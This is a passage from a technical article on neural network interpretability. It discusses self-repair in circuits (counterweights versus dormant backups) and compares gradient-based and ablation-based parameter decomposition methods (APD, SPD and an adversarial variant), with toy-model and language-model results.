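|---|---|---|---|
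| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ½ | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −½ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The measured contribution is a straight line with a slope of −1, and it is negative in the intact model, so Ahmad and colleagues' method would classify the component as a counterweight. But on the clean prompt the component is inactive until the core's signal is gone, as a dormant backup would be. The negative value at dose 1 comes from the component's activity on the contrasting prompt. Requiring the same result on both prompts doesn't help, because the method also gives −1 on the contrasting prompt.

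The paper's evidence from the weights doesn't settle the matter either. Ahmad and colleagues found that the slope tended to be steeper when the core's output direction matched the direction the later component reads, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. This is good evidence that the connection exists before any ablation, but a backup with a threshold also needs a connection to the component it replaces.

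An analyst can separate the two accounts by weakening the core in small steps and measuring the later component's output on each prompt separately. A counterweight's output changes from the first step, in proportion to the signal removed, while a dormant backup's output stays the same until the core falls below some threshold.

Gong and colleagues ran a similar experiment on IOI, without mirrored prompts. They scaled down the three name movers in steps and, at each step, measured how much removing one of the eight backups reduced the logit difference on average.

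| Reduction in the name movers | Average loss from removing a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The loss grew by almost the same amount with each step, and the backups' outputs grew by up to 15%. Random heads showed no such growth. On average, the documented backups are already active in the intact model and respond gradually, which counts against calling them dormant. Averaging over eight heads and many prompts could still hide thresholds that differ between heads or prompts, so curves for single heads on single prompts would be stronger evidence.

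A counterweight can be active without opposing the right answer, because Ahmad and colleagues define counterweights only by their slope. For example, a head with an own contribution of 0.3 and a slope of −0.1 adds 0.2 to the metric in the intact model and 0.3 when the core carries no signal, so it helps in both cases. Name mover 10.0 has a negative slope although it normally promotes the right name, and backup 10.2 helped both before and after Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers. Head 11.2 fits the idea of standing opposition better, because in the same experiment it went from opposing the right answer to supporting it.

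Both kinds of compensation may therefore exist in the same circuit. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component would be a genuine switch if it had almost no effect in the intact model and became active only under ablation, and that their results don't rule out such a component.

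## Choosing between the two when splitting a network's weights into parts

Heads, MLPs and neurons are convenient components because the architecture already defines them, but a network may spread one job over several heads or use one neuron for several jobs. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's weights into parts that are meant to be better units. Learning these parts requires repeatedly estimating which of them matter for each input. The first version of the method used gradients for this, and its successors use ablation.

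### Weights as a sum of parts

We can list all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and write it as a sum of vectors of the same length:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Removing a part means subtracting it from the weights and rerunning the network. The weights can be written as a sum of parts in infinitely many ways, so *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements. The parts must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed on any one input, and each should be simple, which roughly means that it involves few layers and few directions. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, a single part should hold that fact, even if the part spans several layers. Removing that part should make no difference on text that doesn't use the fact.

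The smallest test network compresses five input numbers into two and is trained to recover all five. It computes max(0, WᵀWx + b), where W is a matrix with two rows and five columns. Most of the inputs are usually zero, and each column of W matters only when its input is nonzero, so the natural parts are the five columns.

### Choosing the active parts with gradients

Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025. Its training loop works as follows:

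1. Run the original network on an input and find the gradient of each output with respect to the weights.
2. Take the dot product of each gradient with each part, and combine the results into one score per part.
3. Add up the k parts with the highest scores and run the network with only those weights.
4. Adjust the parts to bring this output closer to the original one, while keeping their sum close to θ and penalising complicated parts.

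The scores used to choose the active parts are based on gradient estimates, since removing a part P from the weights changes an output f by about −∇f · P. Step 3 then tests that choice by removing all the other parts at once.

Braun and colleagues used gradients because ablating every combination of parts would take too many runs. They named the use of gradients as a weakness, since the scores are only first-order approximations and become unreliable when, for example, a softmax is saturated. They suggested integrated gradients or learned masks as possible replacements.

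In an online discussion of the method, one commenter doubted that the weakness mattered because, in their experience, gradient scores, especially integrated gradients, were almost identical to the effects of ablating each component. Another worried that gradients would miss what a network has learned to do most reliably, but didn't know how often this happens in current language models. The measurements described earlier partly support the first commenter's view, but the accuracy of gradient estimates varied greatly between tasks and models.

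Errors also matter more in APD than in a one-off ranking of heads, where an analyst can check the top of the list by exact patching. In APD, the scores determine which parts the next training step adjusts, so a systematic error can push the parts in the wrong direction.

### Defining importance by removal

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey made this argument in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD, June 2025) and replaced the gradient scores with a definition based on ablation. Each part in SPD belongs to a single weight matrix and has the form uvᵀ. It measures how much of the direction v is in the matrix's input and adds that amount of the direction u to the output. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns.

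On each input, every part has a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A mask m multiplies the part, so m = 1 keeps it whole and m = 0 removes it. The allowed masks are

m = g + (1 − g)r, with r anywhere from 0 to 1,

and the masked matrix is

W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ.

Each part has its own r. The importances are correct if the network's output stays approximately the same for every choice of the r's. A part with g = 1 must stay whole, one with g = 0.3 can lose up to 70% of its strength, and one with g = 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. A part is therefore fully unimportant only if we can reduce it by any amount, alone or along with any other unimportant parts, without changing the output.

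There are infinitely many combinations of masks, so training uses random samples:

1. For each part, a tiny network takes the product of v with the matrix's input and predicts g.
2. Draw a random r for each part and calculate the masks.
3. Run the network with the masked weights and compare its output with the original output.
4. Do the same while masking only one layer at a time.
5. Adjust the parts and the predictors to reduce these differences, keep the sum of the parts close to the original weights, and lower the sum of gᵖ over all parts, where p is a positive number.

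Without the last term, the predictors could give every part an importance of 1. Training still uses gradients to adjust the parts and predictors, but not to measure importance.

The masks have to be random because, if the unimportant parts were always removed completely, a wrong split could look better than the right one. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* (2025) illustrates this with a layer that passes a two-dimensional vector on unchanged. The right split has two parts. A wrong split could have eight, each of which reads and writes one of eight directions spaced evenly over a half circle. For an input in one of these directions, keeping only the matching part gives the right output with one part instead of two.

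The eight parts add up to four times the original matrix, so the cheat also needs filler parts that add up to minus three times the matrix and always count as unimportant. Partial removal exposes the cheat. If the other seven parts are on and the filler is off, the output is four times as long as it should be. If the filler is on and the seven are off, the output is twice as long as it should be and points in the opposite direction.

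### Results on the same toy models

Both papers tested their methods on the small network with five inputs and on a larger one that compresses 40 inputs into ten numbers. They compared each column of W with the best-matching part. In the table, a similarity of 1 means that the column and the part point in the same direction, and a length ratio of 1 means that they are equally long.

| Network | APD similarity | APD length ratio | SPD similarity | SPD length ratio |
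|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden numbers | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 hidden numbers | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD found the right directions, but its parts were about 7% to 11% too short. When Bushnaq and colleagues added a layer that passes the hidden activations on unchanged, SPD still found the right parts, but APD didn't.

Another network uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions of the form x + max(0, x). Both methods split the neurons' input weight matrix into 100 parts, one per function. APD also split the output weight matrix into about 100 parts, while SPD found 50 parts that are all active together and so amount to one large part. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's split of the output matrix is wrong because k was poorly chosen.

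A reader objected in *Paper Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, an online discussion of the method, that leaving this matrix whole reveals nothing about how it works. One of the researchers replied that networks probably do apply a single linear map there, because reading out each function separately would add a lot of noise, but agreed that the network was not as good a test as they had hoped. The result is weak evidence for either method because the right answer for this matrix is not independently known.

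APD made more errors when the functions were spread over two layers, and it performed poorly on deeper versions. SPD succeeded with two and three layers, although its results depended on the random seed.

SPD clearly works better on these networks, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from replacing gradients. SPD also dropped the fixed number k and the penalty on complicated parts, and it lets every part learn from almost every input. Bushnaq and colleagues link the shortened parts to the penalty and the disputed matrix to k. A direct test would keep the rest of SPD but calculate the importances from gradients.

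### Two parts that can replace each other

SPD's definition can reveal redundancy that gradients and single removals both miss. In the "either suffices" network, whose output is min(1, a₁ + a₂), both activations are 1, so the masked output is min(1, m₁ + m₂).

| Importance of part 1 | Importance of part 2 | Lowest output with allowed masks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Fails |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Passes |
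| 0 | 1 | 1 | Passes |
| ½ | ½ | 1 | Passes |

Marking both parts unimportant fails because the masks can then remove both. Marking either one important is enough, and so is any pair of importances that adds up to at least 1. So the definition shows that the output needs something from this pair, but not which part should get the credit.

The penalty on gᵖ narrows the choice. The penalty is 1 if one part has all the importance, and 2 × (½)ᵖ if each part has ½. If p is 2, sharing reduces the penalty to ½ and is the better solution. If p is below 1, sharing raises the penalty above 1, so training should give all the importance to one part and none to the other. The definition doesn't determine which part, so the choice may depend on the random starting point.

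The credited part is causally important even though removing it from the intact network changes nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that self-repair can cause this in real networks. Similarly, an importance of 0 doesn't show that a part is useless, because the part may be a complete substitute for another.

The result also depends on the predictor's input. Suppose that on some inputs only a₁ is active and on others only a₂, so each part is sometimes indispensable. SPD's predictor for a part receives only that part's own signal, which is the same whether or not the other part is active. It must therefore give both parts an importance of 1 even when they are active together. A predictor that receives information from the whole network could assign importance to just one of them when both are active.

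In episode 41 of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked Lee Sharkey, who worked on both methods, whether the approach assumes that a network has one true decomposition. Sharkey was undecided and suggested that the best explanation may be the shortest and simplest one. Two interchangeable parts would still be tied under that standard.

The case is different when parts cancel each other, as in F = 1 + a₁ − a₂, again with both activations at 1. Removing both parts leaves the output at 1, but removing only one changes it to 0 or 2. Under a test that always removed all the unimportant parts together, both could count as unimportant, whereas under SPD's definition both are important.

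### From random to adversarial masks

Training with random masks can miss rare failures. Suppose ten parts could each supply the whole output and training has marked all ten unimportant. The output falls only if the ten masks add up to less than 1. This happens about once in 3.6 million random draws (10 factorial), so the failure would almost never occur during training.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that training with random masks alone left combinations of masks that ruined the output. They kept the definition of importance but added an adversary, an optimiser that searches the allowed masks for those that do the most damage. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Because the adversary follows gradients, it can also miss damaging masks. In the example with ten parts, the output is flat around almost every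 random starting point, so the gradient gives the search no direction.

VPD also uses one transformer to predict all the importances from activations throughout the model, and adds a penalty on parts that are important on many inputs. The exponent p in the penalty on importances falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so for two interchangeable parts, this penalty at first favours sharing the importance and later favours giving it all to one part.

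VPD split the 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were still in use after training. On average, 205 of these had an importance above zero at each token position. In separate runs, the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 while the number available varied by a factor of eight, so the method doesn't keep producing narrower parts when more are available.

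| Weights used | Prediction loss | Share of original training needed to reach this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Parts with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The selected parts preserve much of the model's behaviour, but those in the last row perform only as well as the original model did after 12% of its training.

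The adversary does far more damage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore matter a great deal, and the decomposition doesn't strictly meet its own definition.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring a decomposition to withstand every possible ablation of its unused parts would be too strict. Suppose 10,000 unused parts each shift a logit by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Their effects cancel, but an adversary that removes only the downward ones raises the logit by 50. To limit how closely ablations can be tailored to each text, they evaluate the model with an adversary that must use the same values of r for every text in a batch. They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest that a decomposition should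 at least withstand the ablations people would realistically want to perform.

### What full removal leaves out

The choice of test greatly changes the explanation of a single prediction. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". One search for a small set of parts responsible for this prediction required only that the set work with the other parts removed. A second search also required the set to work under random and adversarial masks on the other parts.

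| Parts in the set | Probability of "her", others removed | Others masked at random | Others masked by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six parts are enough to produce "her", but they can't suppress parts that favour other words. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that many published circuits probably have the same problem, because researchers found them without testing partial and selective removals. The warning is reasonable, but the adversary can also put the model in states that no input produces. The smaller set's failure therefore shows that its explanation is fragile, but doesn't show that all 150 parts contribute to the answer in the intact model.

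In another example, the model has to close an angle bracket. Removing one MLP part lowers the probability of the right symbol from 0.547 to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. In log odds, the separate drops are 1.86 and 1.32, and the joint drop is 3.22. This is almost exactly their sum, so the two parts don't appear to be redundant.

VPD uses ablation to choose which parts belong in the explanation, but it still uses gradients to estimate how those parts influence one another. To draw a graph of these influences, the researchers multiply the gradient of the later part's activation with respect to the earlier part's activation by the earlier part's activation and importance. They block the gradient through all other parts, so the score covers only direct influence. They acknowledge that these scores can misjudge the strength of a connection and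 that the graph alone can't reproduce the model's computation.

Scaling up the method takes a lot of compute. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore look only for the parts that process chosen inputs and group everything else into one large part. They report that this recovers reproducible circuits in transformers trained on the Pile.
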